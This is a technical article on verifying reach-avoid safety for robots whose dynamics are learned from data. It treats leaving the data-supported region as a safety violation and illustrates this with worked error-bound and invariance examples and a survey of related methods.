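# Treating departure from the training data as a safety violation in reach-avoid problems with learned dynamics

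## Reach-avoid problems, learned models and the limits of their data

In a reach-avoid problem, a system must reach a goal set without first entering an unsafe set. For example, a robot may have to cross a room to its charging dock without hitting the furniture or falling down the stairs. Control engineers have methods for proving, before the system runs, that a controller will succeed, but these proofs rely on a mathematical model of the system. When the model is fitted to recorded data, often as a neural network, a proof is only as reliable as the model's predictions, which are reliable at best where there were data. One remedy is to treat everything outside the region covered by the data as an obstacle. The proof must then show that the system reaches its goal, or runs forever, without colliding or leaving that region.

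### A robot crosses a room

The robot's *state* x is the list of numbers that describe its present situation, here its position on the floor and its heading. Its *control* u is the command it receives at each step, say a forward speed and a turning rate. The *dynamics* f give the next state from these two:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

A *policy* π chooses the control from the state. The policy and the dynamics together form a *closed loop*, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), which runs on its own once it has a starting state. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe the whole field this way in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, adding a term for disturbances such as a wrinkle in the carpet.

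Nobody knows f exactly, since wheels slip and battery voltage drops. *Learned dynamics* are a substitute g, fitted to recorded transitions (a state x, a control u and the next state) so that g(x, u) is close to the recorded next state.

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) require a run to reach the target before it first enters the forbidden set. Observing many successful runs does not prove that every run will succeed. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes searching for a failing run, which can expose a fault, from verification, which aims to prove that every run meets the requirement. If the robot may start anywhere inside a circle on the floor, that proof must cover infinitely many runs.

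The usual way out is to move whole sets of states forward instead of single ones. The *reachable set* Rₜ contains every state the system could occupy at step t. It begins as the starting set R₀ and grows by the rule

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Rₜ }.

Given a goal set G and an unsafe set A, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) tests whether the final reachable set lies inside the goal, Rₙ ⊆ G, and whether every reachable set from t = 0 to n avoids the unsafe set, Rₜ ∩ A = ∅.

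Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed when the system includes a neural network, so a checker computes larger sets, often boxes, that are guaranteed to contain them. If the boxes pass the test, the exact sets pass too, but the boxes can fail even when the exact sets would pass. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated unicycle starts near the point (0, 1) and must reach a goal around (7, 7) past two obstacles. Under a simple affine policy, every sampled run missed the obstacles, but the boxes overlapped one, so the checker could not prove the policy safe. The boxes cleared both obstacles under a small neural-network policy trained with a penalty on loose boxes, and the unicycle reached the goal in 24 steps.

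### When the checker trusts the model everywhere

Chaudhury and colleagues had the unicycle's equations of motion, so their proof applied to the system they were simulating. If g replaces f, the same computation proves a statement about g. Suppose the robot was recorded only on carpet, but the floor beside the stairs is polished wood. The network still predicts a next state there, though the recordings don't constrain that prediction. It may well predict the tight turn the robot would have made on carpet. The predicted sets then turn away from the stairs and pass both tests, so the computation certifies the motion as safe even though the real robot slides over the edge.

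Optimisation makes this worse. A planner that compares thousands of control sequences tends to favour those whose performance the model overestimates. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) use the established term *model exploitation* for this and warn that the resulting commands can be catastrophic.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a *safety filter*, which is a component that passes on a controller's action if the action looks safe and replaces it otherwise. The paper's example is a Dubins car, a textbook vehicle that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It must keep out of a grey disc and a purple rectangle. The car's model is a *world model*, meaning learned dynamics that use camera images and a compressed internal state, the *latent* state. The model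 did not learn from its training data what happens when the car enters the rectangle. Given a steering sequence that leads there, it predicts that the car will drive in and then reappear in a safe spot elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, the car moves at one metre per second in steps of a twentieth of a second, so a real step covers five centimetres.

A filter that derives its safety estimates from such imagined runs will rate driving into the rectangle as safe. Seo and colleagues add that these overoptimistic estimates can also make the filter unreliable on hazards that are in the data.

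*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why the car lands somewhere familiar and not just anywhere. It compares a widely used type of world model with networks that predict physical states directly, on four simulated tasks including pole balancing and running. From an unfamiliar start, the direct predictions became unstable and their measured uncertainty was high. The world model's predictions drifted back towards regions with plenty of data, where the measured uncertainty fell even though the predictions remained far from the true system. The paper presents its pictures of this drift as observations, not definitive findings, but the pattern fits the jumping car well.

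Larger models still have this problem. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks, and it still predicted physically impossible events, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play when a point is scored. These events were most frequent in states with little data. Hansen and Wang conclude that such failures are mainly a problem of data coverage. If they are right, it is sensible to use the boundary of the data to warn of them.

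### The data support and the augmented unsafe set

The *data support* D is the set that a method treats as covered by its training data. It can be a set of states, but more often it has to be a set of state-control pairs, D ⊆ X × U, where X is the space of all states and U the space of all controls. A familiar state with an unfamiliar control then counts as unsupported. For example, if the robot has gone through the kitchen doorway a thousand times at walking pace but never at full speed, the model's prediction for full speed there is a guess.

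The jumping car gives a second reason. It lands in a place the data covers well, so a test that checks only predicted states does not flag the suspicious transition. When Seo and colleagues tested one kind of detector on their Dubins car, the resulting filter recognised 56% of the unsafe states if the detector received only the latent state, and 87% if it also received the control.

There are several usual ways of drawing D:

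- Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, place a ball of fixed radius around each training pair they keep and take the union of the balls.
- Kang and colleagues estimate how densely the training pairs lie and keep every pair whose density exceeds a threshold.
- Seo and colleagues, like Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, train an *ensemble*, several networks on the same task, and keep the pairs on which the networks roughly agree.

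Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the system itself.

Everything outside D is the *unsupported region*. Joined to the original unsafe set, it gives the *augmented unsafe set*

A⁺ = (A × U) ∪ ((X × U) ∖ D).

In words, a pair is forbidden if its state is unsafe, whatever the control, or if the pair lies outside the data. When the policy is fixed, each state comes with exactly one control, and the formula shrinks to a set of states:

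A⁺ = A ∪ { x : (x, π(x)) ∉ D }.

This deals with the imagined jump as long as D excludes the pair from which the jump departs, because the run then counts as a violation at that pair, wherever the model puts the car afterwards. However, the checker also rules out safe floor that nobody recorded. If the charging dock stands on such floor, the problem has no solution until someone collects more data.

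### The error bound and three uses of the set

There seems to be a circle here. The checker uses g to find out whether the system leaves the region where g is reliable. What breaks the circle is an *error bound*, a number ε such that

‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every pair (x, u) in D.

The checker can now widen each predicted set by ε on all sides:

Rₜ₊₁ = { g(x, π(x)) + e : x ∈ Rₜ, ‖e‖ ≤ ε }.

If the real state lies in Rₜ, and every state in Rₜ, paired with its control, lies in D, then the real next state must lie in Rₜ₊₁. By induction, the computed sets contain the real state up to and including the first set with a state-control pair outside D. The guarantee does not extend past that set.

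The most direct way to use A⁺ is to substitute it for A when solving the reach-avoid problem. If the test succeeds, the robot reaches the dock and stays in the region covered by the model's training data throughout the trip.

Some systems, such as a patrol robot or a heating plant, have no target to reach and must keep running. The question for them is whether they can stay within the training data indefinitely. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as when a robot is moving at full speed half a metre from a wall. Similarly, Kang and colleagues note that a familiar action can lead to a state in which no familiar action exists. The remedy in both cases is an invariant set, which has stronger and weaker versions.

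- A set S is *forward-invariant* under a policy π if the system never leaves it once inside: x ∈ S implies f(x, π(x)) ∈ S.
- It is *control-invariant* if some control can keep the system in: for every x ∈ S there is a permitted u with f(x, u) ∈ S.
- It is *robustly* forward-invariant if the policy keeps the system in S for every error within the bound: g(x, π(x)) + e ∈ S for every x ∈ S and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε.

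We can use the last property to draw conclusions about the real system only if the pairs (x, π(x)) for x in S also lie in D, because the bound does not hold outside D.

Checking that one set lies inside another can be enough to prove invariance. In another unicycle experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues computed the box for step 22, moved it forward one step, and found that the new box lay inside the old one. A unicycle anywhere in the old box will therefore be in it at every later step. The box ran from about 8.4 to 13.9 along one axis, while the goal region was one unit wide, so staying in the box does not guarantee reaching the goal. Invariance and reaching the goal can still support each other. Fontanari and colleagues note that when the target is itself control-invariant, the set of states from which the system can reach it safely is control-invariant too.

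A more modest use of the boundary is to stop the analysis at the *first-exit step*, the first step at which the computed reachable set is no longer contained in D. The checker reports only what holds up to that point. Departure ends the analysis but does not count as a failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly cuts an imagined run short when accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold, without scoring the run as unsafe. *MOReL* (2020) is harsher and sends every unknown state-action pair to a permanent halt state with a penalty. The three uses of the boundary can give different verdicts on the same system.

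### Support is not accuracy

All of this depends on ε, and drawing D does not establish it, because support describes where the recordings lie, not how far g is from f. Kang and colleagues state that being in the data does not guarantee a correct prediction, and that they adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used. A prediction within the data can still be wrong if the network is too crude for the system it imitates, if f changes sharply between two neighbouring recordings, or if the world has changed since the recordings were made.

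Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case of that last kind in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a Dubins car, then added a slippery zone in which the car travels 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble score was not noticeably different inside the zone, and it stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks agreed on the same wrong predictions. The actual prediction error, measured by comparing each forecast with the next camera image, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. The training data contained similar positions, headings and steering commands. Only the dynamics f had changed, so no boundary drawn from that data could have revealed the change.

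A model that has learned the correct physics may also predict well far from its training data, and Knuth and colleagues say only that accuracy may degrade outside their trusted domain. The constraint can therefore forbid regions where the model is accurate, which needlessly restricts the system. Permitting a region where the model is wrong is more dangerous, because the certificate covers that region.

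Every method therefore needs a basis for inferring accuracy from support. Knuth and colleagues use a limit on how fast the model's error can change between neighbouring pairs. The error at a new pair is then at most the error at the nearest training pair plus that limit times the distance between the two. They have to estimate the limit from samples, so the error bound holds only with a stated probability. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that their networks have enough capacity and that the model's average prediction is right inside the support. Either way, the result is a *conditional guarantee*, a safety claim that holds only if its premises about the model and the data support are true. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the accuracy premise fails and the support test cannot detect the failure.

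## One small system checked in three ways

Picture a robot driving along the crown of a cambered road. Its state x is one number, its distance in metres to the left of the centre line, with negative values to the right. The slope makes any offset grow by a fifth at each step, and steering can shift the robot by up to 0.3 metres either way. Its learned model is

g(x, u) = 1.2x + u, with −0.3 ≤ u ≤ 0.3.

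The recordings cover every offset up to 2 metres on both sides, each combined with every permitted steering command. The data support can therefore be written as a set of states alone, D = [−2, 2]. Inside D, the model's prediction is wrong by at most ε = 0.05 metres per step. Ditches begin 3 metres from the centre line, so the unsafe set A contains every state with |x| ≥ 3. Adding the states outside D gives the augmented unsafe set A⁺, which contains every state with |x| > 2.

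### The induction

The computed sets, widened by ε at each step, contain the real state up to and including the first set that leaves D.

If x₀ ∈ R₀ and the sets R₀, R₁, …, Rₖ₋₁ all lie in D, then xₜ ∈ Rₜ for every t from 0 to k.

The proof is by induction on t. The case t = 0 is an assumption. For the step, take any t < k with xₜ ∈ Rₜ. Since Rₜ ⊆ D, the error e = f(xₜ, uₜ) − g(xₜ, uₜ) satisfies |e| ≤ ε. Then xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ) + e, which is one of the points that make up Rₜ₊₁. ∎

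The condition covers the sets up to step k − 1, but the conclusion also covers the set at step k. The proof also works for boxes larger than the exact sets, though these may extend outside D at an earlier step.

For an interval [a, b] and a fixed steering command u, the rule for the next set is simple arithmetic:

[a, b] → [1.2a + u − 0.05, 1.2b + u + 0.05].

Shrinking the support by 0.05 at each end and checking unwidened predictions against it would not be enough here, because errors build up from step to step. Knuth and colleagues can shrink the support in their planner because they also require feedback that corrects each error at the next step.

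Work on systems with known equations uses the same induction without the condition on D. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replace the curved functions in a known formula with polynomials and add a rigorous error set at each step. Because they have the formula, they can recompute the error for whatever set the system has reached. With a learned model, the formula for f is unknown, and the error bound of 0.05 holds only in a fixed region.

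### Stopping at the first exit

Let the robot start somewhere in [0.5, 0.6] and drive without steering, so u = 0. Applying the rule repeatedly gives these sets, shown beside the upper end that the model would predict if it had no error:

| Step | Lower end | Upper end | Upper end, model alone | Inside D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | yes |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.770 | 0.720 | yes |
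| 2 | 0.610 | 0.974 | 0.864 | yes |
| 3 | 0.682 | 1.219 | 1.037 | yes |
| 4 | 0.768 | 1.513 | 1.244 | yes |
| 5 | 0.872 | 1.865 | 1.493 | yes |
| 6 | 0.996 | 2.288 | 1.792 | no |

The first-exit step is 6. The set for step 6 still contains the real state, because every state the robot could occupy at step 5 was supported and the error bound held for the move from step 5 to step 6. Since 2.288 is less than 3, the robot is certain to be clear of the ditch at step 6. The checker can therefore guarantee safety for steps 0 to 6.

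It guarantees nothing about step 7, because the camber may steepen beyond the recorded strip. The real dynamics might be 1.2x + u + 0.05 for |x| ≤ 2 and 1.6x + u further out. This system satisfies every premise of the example. Started at 0.6, it reaches 2.288 at step 6, which the table allows, and then 3.661 at step 7, which is in the ditch. A checker that kept using the same error bound would have computed an upper end of 2.796 for step 7 and classified that step as safe.

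The rule is therefore to keep the first set that leaves D and discard every set after it. Discarding that first set too would be sound but would lose a valid step. The kept set must still pass the test against the unsafe set. If the ditch began at 2.2 metres, the enclosure would still be valid at step 6, but safety would be guaranteed only through step 5.

The first-exit step describes the computed sets, not when the robot itself will leave. Without steering, a robot that starts at 0.6 leaves D at step 6 if every error pushes it outwards. One that starts at 0.5 stays until step 11 if every error pushes it back towards the centre. All other runs without steering leave in between. If the robot measures its position as 1.7 at step 6, the checker can start again from that point with a fresh set.

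Most of the growth in the table comes from the factor 1.2, which magnifies old errors along with everything else. After t steps the accumulated allowance for error is

0.05 × (1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2ᵗ⁻¹) = 0.25 × (1.2ᵗ − 1).

At step 5 this is 0.372, which is more than seven times the single-step error and is the difference between 1.493 and 1.865 in the table. The model on its own would not leave D until step 7, one step later than the enclosures do.

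### Staying for ever

With steering, the robot can do better than a promise that expires. Let the policy be u = −0.24x, which steers towards the centre in proportion to the offset. The closed loop under the model is 1.2x − 0.24x = 0.96x. For any x in S = [−1.25, 1.25], the next state satisfies

|next x| ≤ 0.96 × 1.25 + 0.05 = 1.25,

so it lies in S again. The steering command is at most 0.24 × 1.25 = 0.3, which is just within the limit, and S lies inside D, so the error bound applies throughout. S is therefore robustly forward-invariant. If the robot starts in S, each computed set lies in S and hence in D, and no first-exit step ever occurs. The horizon is unbounded.

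The number 1.25 is as large as possible, because no policy can guarantee that a robot starting beyond it will stay inside the recorded strip. At an offset c, the slope pushes the robot outwards by 0.2c and the error may add 0.05, while steering can take away at most 0.3. The robot can therefore hold its position only if 0.2c + 0.05 ≤ 0.3, which means c ≤ 1.25.

If the checker leaves out the model error, the condition becomes 0.2c ≤ 0.3, so c can be as large as 1.5. Under u = −0.2x, the model's closed loop is next x = x, and the checker certifies [−1.5, 1.5] as invariant. This interval lies inside D, half a metre from either edge, so a test that only compares it with D passes it.

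Yet the certificate is false for the real robot. Start it at 1.5 with full steering, u = −0.3, and let the error be +0.05 at every step, which the bound allows. Its positions are then

1.55, 1.61, 1.682, 1.768, 1.872, 1.996, 2.146.

The robot leaves the certified interval at once and the data support at step 7, after which nothing is known about where it goes. No better policy could have kept it within the data support, because the steering is already at its limit and the excess over 1.25 still grows by a fifth at each step.

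An error of 5 centimetres removes 25 centimetres of certified road on each side. In general, the largest invariant interval reaches (0.3 − ε)/0.2, so each extra centimetre of error removes another 5 centimetres. This holds up to ε = 0.25. Beyond that, no invariant interval exists, because the error alone can push the robot further than steering can bring it back. The loss depends on the dynamics, and the same error of 5 centimetres would remove far less if the road pulled the robot back towards the centre.

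### Reaching a goal and staying there

For the reach-avoid version, let the goal be G = [−0.05, 0.05], a strip 10 centimetres wide around the centre line. The robot must reach G without entering A⁺, so it must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The policy uses u = −1.2x, intended to cancel the whole offset in one step, and applies the maximum steering when that would exceed the limits.

Take any start with |x| ≤ 1.2. While the offset is above 0.25, the policy steers at its limit, and the worst error makes the next offset 1.2x − 0.3 + 0.05. From 1.2, the upper bound on the offset therefore follows the formula

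1.25 − 0.05 × 1.2ᵗ.

The bound on the offset falls slowly at first, from 1.19 after one step to 1.126 after five, and then faster, to 0.326 at step 16 and 0.141 at step 17. Once the offset is below 0.25, the steering can cancel all of it, leaving only the latest error, which is at most 0.05. The robot is therefore in G by step 18. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other side of the road, and a smaller starting offset gives a smaller bound. All the sets stay within [−1.2, 1.2], so they avoid A⁺ with a margin.

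The model alone would have predicted arrival in nine steps. The number of steps grows quickly as the starting point gets closer to the limit, and a robot starting at 1.24 may need 27. If it starts at exactly 1.25, persistent outward errors hold it in place. An invariance proof covers that start because the robot never leaves, but a reach-avoid proof doesn't because the robot never arrives.

The robot stays in G after step 18 if G is itself invariant. For any x in G, the policy applies u = −1.2x, a command of at most 0.06 in magnitude, which cancels the predicted offset completely. The next state is then just the error, which lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so it is in G. The induction therefore continues with G as the computed set for every later step, and "in the goal by step 18" becomes "in the goal from step 18 onwards".

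If the robot switched off its steering on arrival, the goal strip would no longer be invariant. The upper end of the computed set would grow from 0.05 to 0.11, then to 0.182, and would leave D twelve steps after arrival. A finite-horizon proof of arrival extends to all later steps only if the policy used after arrival keeps the system in the goal.

Fontanari and colleagues observe that the set of states from which a system can safely reach an invariant target is typically larger than the target. Here the target is 0.1 metres wide, and the interval of starts proved above is 2.4 metres wide. The researchers point to a use in predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. If each plan must end in an invariant set, a controller that finds a valid plan at one step is guaranteed to find one at the next.

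### A start outside the data

Suppose a robot starts at 2.2 metres, beyond the recorded strip but still 80 centimetres from the ditch. A checker that uses only the original unsafe set and keeps applying the 0.05 bound computes worst-case offsets of 2.39, 2.618, 2.892 and 3.220 metres under full steering. Only the fourth offset reaches the ditch, so the checker certifies three safe steps. The recordings don't support that claim, because the 0.05 bound describes only the strip up to 2 metres. If the surface beyond it were loose gravel, the robot could be in the ditch after one step.

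With the augmented unsafe set, the checker rejects the start immediately because 2.2 is already in A⁺. The rejection means that the checker won't certify the start, not that the robot will crash. Xie and Alanwar make this distinction explicit by having their tool return only PROVEN or UNKNOWN. UNKNOWN covers both dangerous systems and safe ones that the method cannot prove safe.

A start at 1.3 metres separates the three uses of the boundary more finely. All the entries below assume the reach-avoid policy:

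| Start | Stop at first exit | Invariance | Reach-avoid with A⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | no exit occurs | stays in [−1.25, 1.25] for ever | in the goal by step 18 |
| 1.3 | safe through step 15 | not proved | not proved |
| 2.2 | nothing beyond the start | not proved | refused at once |

From 1.3, the computed set first extends outside D at step 15, when its upper end is 2.020. Stopping there gives fifteen steps of guaranteed safety. The other two checks give no guarantee, because some permitted sequence of errors carries the robot out of D. With no errors, the same robot would reach the centre line in twelve steps. The fifteen guaranteed steps are useful if the robot can stop or take a new measurement in that time, and of little use otherwise.

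### The same check in older methods

Control engineers were analysing simplified models on bounded domains long before they used neural networks to build them. Computing reachable sets is fairly easy for linear dynamics but much harder for nonlinear ones, so they replaced known nonlinear equations with linear approximations that were close in a limited region.

*Hybridization* does this region by region. In *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems*, Asarin, Dang and Girard (2007) cut the state space into cells and give each cell a simpler approximation of the dynamics. They add an uncertain input large enough to cover the approximation's error everywhere in the cell. They prove that every trajectory of the original system is then also a trajectory of the simplified one, provided it does not cross between cells infinitely often in a finite time. The original system is therefore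 safe if the simplified one is.

They also bound how far apart two trajectories from the same start can drift by time t:

(δ/λ)(e^{λt} − 1),

where δ is the largest discrepancy in the rate of change and λ limits how sharply the dynamics can vary from place to place. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the sum 0.25 × (1.2ᵗ − 1) in the road example. In both formulas the accumulated error is proportional to the error of the approximation and grows exponentially with time.

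A grid of cells requires much more computation as the number of state variables rises. Asarin and colleagues' linear version divides each cube of an n-dimensional grid into n! pieces. The survey *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes fixed grids as impractical beyond three dimensions and presents a dynamic alternative. The engineer builds one domain around the starting set, fits a linear approximation there, and computes reachable sets until one leaves the domain. The engineer then undoes the last step, builds a new domain around the current set, and continues.

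The last step has to be undone here because the system moves in continuous time. In the road example, time is discrete and the set for the exit step is sound. The robot at 1.865 jumps to its next position in a single move, and the error bound at 1.865 applies to the whole move. A continuous system passes through every point on the way. If it crosses the edge of the domain partway through a step, the bound no longer limits its speed for the rest of that step, so the set computed for the end of the step may be wrong.

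After an exit, an engineer who knows f can always build another domain and calculate a new error bound for it. With a learned model, the bound depends on recorded data, so moving the domain requires data from the new region. Leaving the data support therefore has to count as a failure or an end to the analysis, whereas leaving a hybridization cell is routine.

*Conservative linearization*, a closely related method, also has a circular dependency. In *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss fit a linear approximation around the current set and bound its error. That error depends on how far the reachable set spreads during the step, and the spread depends on the error. They therefore fix an admissible error first, compute how large the reachable set could become with it, and calculate the actual error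 over that enlarged set. If the actual error is within the admissible one, the step is sound. If not, they split the current set in two and try each half separately.

Splitting works there because a linear approximation is more accurate over a smaller set. It would help less on the cambered road, where ε stays at 0.05 however small the set is. For example, cutting the starting interval [0.5, 0.6] in half leaves both halves with a first-exit step of 6, and the upper end of the lower half reaches 2.139.

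One older technique comes particularly close to treating departure as a safety violation. *Scalable static hybridization methods for analysis of nonlinear systems* describes how numerical simulations can guide the placement of domains so that they don't have to cover the whole state space. The reachable states might then leave the domains, so the method adds *error modes* to the simplified system to confirm that the reachable states stay inside. An error mode plays the same role as the unsupported region in A⁺, but its boundary comes from a choice of domain rather than a lack of data.

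### Tools for neural-network models

Some current methods use a neural network as the simplified model of a system whose equations are known. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a network to imitate such a system, then use an automatic solver to prove an error bound over a chosen region X. If the solver finds a point where the error is too large, they add that point to the training samples and train again. The final bound is proven for all of X rather than estimated from samples.

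Their definition of a trajectory requires it to stay in X, and the set of bad states must lie in X too. The theorem that transfers safety from the network to the original system therefore does not cover a run that leaves X. With X = [−2, 2], the cambered road's ditches would lie outside the problem. Their method works in continuous time, so a user could close the gap by marking a thin band just inside the edge of X as bad. No continuous path can leave X without crossing the band, so a proof that the system never touches the band would also prove that it never leaves X.

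The band does not work in discrete time because a robot can jump over it in one move. On the road, a robot at 1.9 metres with no steering can reach 2.33 metres in one move, which takes it past a band between 1.95 and 2 metres. The checker must instead test whether each computed set lies entirely in X.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to discrete time and larger networks. It divides X into boxes, bounds the original dynamics in each box from above and below by linear functions, and uses these bounds to prove that the network stays within ε of the original dynamics. If the bounds are too loose to settle whether it does, the method splits the box. It handles systems with up to seven dimensions. The paper then treats ε as a bounded disturbance, as in the road example, and writes the condition x ∈ X beside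 the resulting equation. A reachability proof that uses the network must establish that condition separately at each step.

The proof does not need the exact equations for f, but it needs linear functions that are known to enclose f. In the learned-dynamics problem, only recorded transitions are available, and they do not provide such functions without a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast f can change between recordings.

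Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, work directly with models learned from data. Their tool, DiffReach, computes reachable sets for neural-network dynamics and controllers fast enough to use while a robot is planning. They demonstrate it on a robot pushing a T-shaped block, including on hardware, and on simulated quadrotors. In the largest test, which had six coupled quadrotors and 72 state variables in total, DiffReach computed the sets in about a fifth of a second.

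DiffReach does not check data support. Its algorithms propagate a set through the network wherever the set goes, and Shen and Chou state that "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". The sets therefore correspond to the "model alone" column in the table above, with uncertainty about the starting state but no allowance for ε. In their experiments, the realised trajectories closely matched the computed regions. This is encouraging evidence about those runs, but it does not bound the error elsewhere.

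They suggest adding calibrated error bounds, for instance from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out data to set a bound that new cases of the same kind will satisfy with a chosen probability. That guarantee doesn't cover states unlike any in the data, so the bound would still need a boundary. The tool's planner already penalises action sequences whose reachable sets violate constraints such as avoiding a collision, and Rₜ ⊆ D could be added as another constraint on those sets. Because the planner only adds a penalty, it can still choose a sequence that violates the constraint if the task cost is low enough. For a proof over H steps, it would have to reject any sequence whose widened sets leave D before step H.

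## Planning inside a trusted domain: Knuth, Chou, Ozay and Berenson

In 2020, Knuth and colleagues built a motion planner that rejects every step outside the data instead of penalising it. The planner, LMTD-RRT (Learned Models in Trusted Domains), is a version of the *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), which grows branches from the robot's current state by trying random controls until one branch ends close enough to the goal. LMTD-RRT predicts each branch with the learned dynamics g. It keeps a branch only if the branch stays in the data support, which the researchers call the *trusted domain* D, and clears the obstacles by a margin. Feedback must also be able to keep the real robot on the branch.

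### The error bound

The limit on how fast the model's error, f − g, can change from one pair in D to another is called a *Lipschitz constant*, L. Taking the worst case over the whole domain gives a single error bound,

ε = L b + e,

where b is the largest distance from any pair in D to its nearest training pair, and e is the largest error at a training pair in D. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, so ε is about 0.186. Denser data reduce b, and a closer fit reduces e.

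LMTD-RRT first drops every training pair whose error exceeds the average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, between three and eight in the experiments. D is made up of balls of radius r around the remaining pairs, so it can leave out a region that has plenty of data but where the model fits badly.

The algorithm has to find the radius r by trial, because ε depends on D and D depends on r. It starts with a small r, estimates L over the resulting domain and computes ε. If r is not larger than ε, it raises r to slightly above ε and repeats these steps. If L reaches 1, it stops without finding a radius.

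### Estimating L from samples

Nobody can compute L exactly, since that would require the real next state at every pair in D. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slopes in a random sample:

1. Draw many random couples of points in D. For each couple, divide the difference between the two errors by the distance between the points, and record the largest of these slopes.
2. Repeat this many times to get a collection of largest slopes.
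3. Fit a *reverse Weibull distribution* to the collection. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Add an allowance for the uncertainty of the fit. For a confidence of 0.975, the allowance is 1.96 standard errors.

The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of largest and smallest values. One of its theorems implies that if the distribution of the largest slopes converges as the samples grow, the limit belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit, so the method tests whether the recorded slopes fit that family and reports failure if they do not.

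The theorem's figure of 0.975 holds only in the limit of infinitely large samples. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the sample does not contradict the fit. Suppose the error is smooth except for one sharp bump that fills a ten-thousandth of D. A thousand random points will miss the bump about nine times in ten, and the slopes between them may fit the curve very well.

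Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole space, so samples from part of the space can give a lower confidence bound on it but not an upper one. Knuth and colleagues get an upper estimate by assuming that the steepest slopes in D continue the pattern of the slopes in the sample.

Their method builds partly on CLEVER, which uses extreme value theory to estimate how large a disturbance a neural network can withstand. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that CLEVER can report more robustness than a network has. The same objection applies to L. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also shows that a Lipschitz constant becomes harder to estimate as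 the number of dimensions grows, whatever the function. Random points in a high-dimensional space are rarely close together, so the slopes between them average over long distances and can miss a short steep stretch.

These problems don't arise if L is known. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) derives bounds for another type of network that also grow with the distance to the training data and hold with certainty when the Lipschitz constants are known. When L is unknown, researchers still use extreme values to estimate it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests the same sampling method for robots that explore while they learn.

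### A margin inside the domain

A plan that runs along the edge of D is unsafe, because a model error of up to ε can push the real robot across the edge. LMTD-RRT therefore requires planned pairs to lie in a smaller set, D_ε, which contains the pairs at least ε away from everything outside D. Mathematicians call this shrinking *erosion*.

Checking whether a point lies in an eroded union of balls is hard in general, because covering the region around the point may take several overlapping balls. When r is larger than ε, the planner only has to find the training pair nearest to the planned pair and check that the distance between them is at most r − ε. Everything within ε of the planned pair then lies within r of that training pair, and so in D.

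This is where L < 1 comes in. No pair in D is further than r from a training pair, so ε is at most L r + e. Choosing

r > e / (1 − L)

makes r larger than L r + e, and therefore larger than ε. Such an r exists only if L is below 1. For example, let L = 0.2 and e = 0.1. Any r above 0.125 will do, and with r = 0.3 the error bound is at most 0.16, so the planner can accept every pair within 0.14 of a training pair. If L were 1.2, the bound could be as large as 0.46, and no ball of radius 0.3 could contain the required margin. In the experiments, ordinary training to reduce the average squared error was enough to bring L below 1.

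### Correcting each error in one step

The margin covers one step's error, so the controller must remove that error before the next one arrives. Knuth and colleagues use a *control-affine* model, in which the control enters linearly:

g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x) u.

Suppose the plan goes from xₖ to xₖ₊₁, but the robot has ended up at a slightly different state x̃ₖ. The controller replaces the planned control uₖ with a corrected control ũₖ that solves

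g₀(x̃ₖ) + g₁(x̃ₖ) ũₖ = xₖ₊₁.

The model predicts that the robot will then return to the plan in one step. Finding the controls that do this means solving a system of linear equations with one equation for each state variable and one unknown for each control, so the method requires at least as many controls as state variables.

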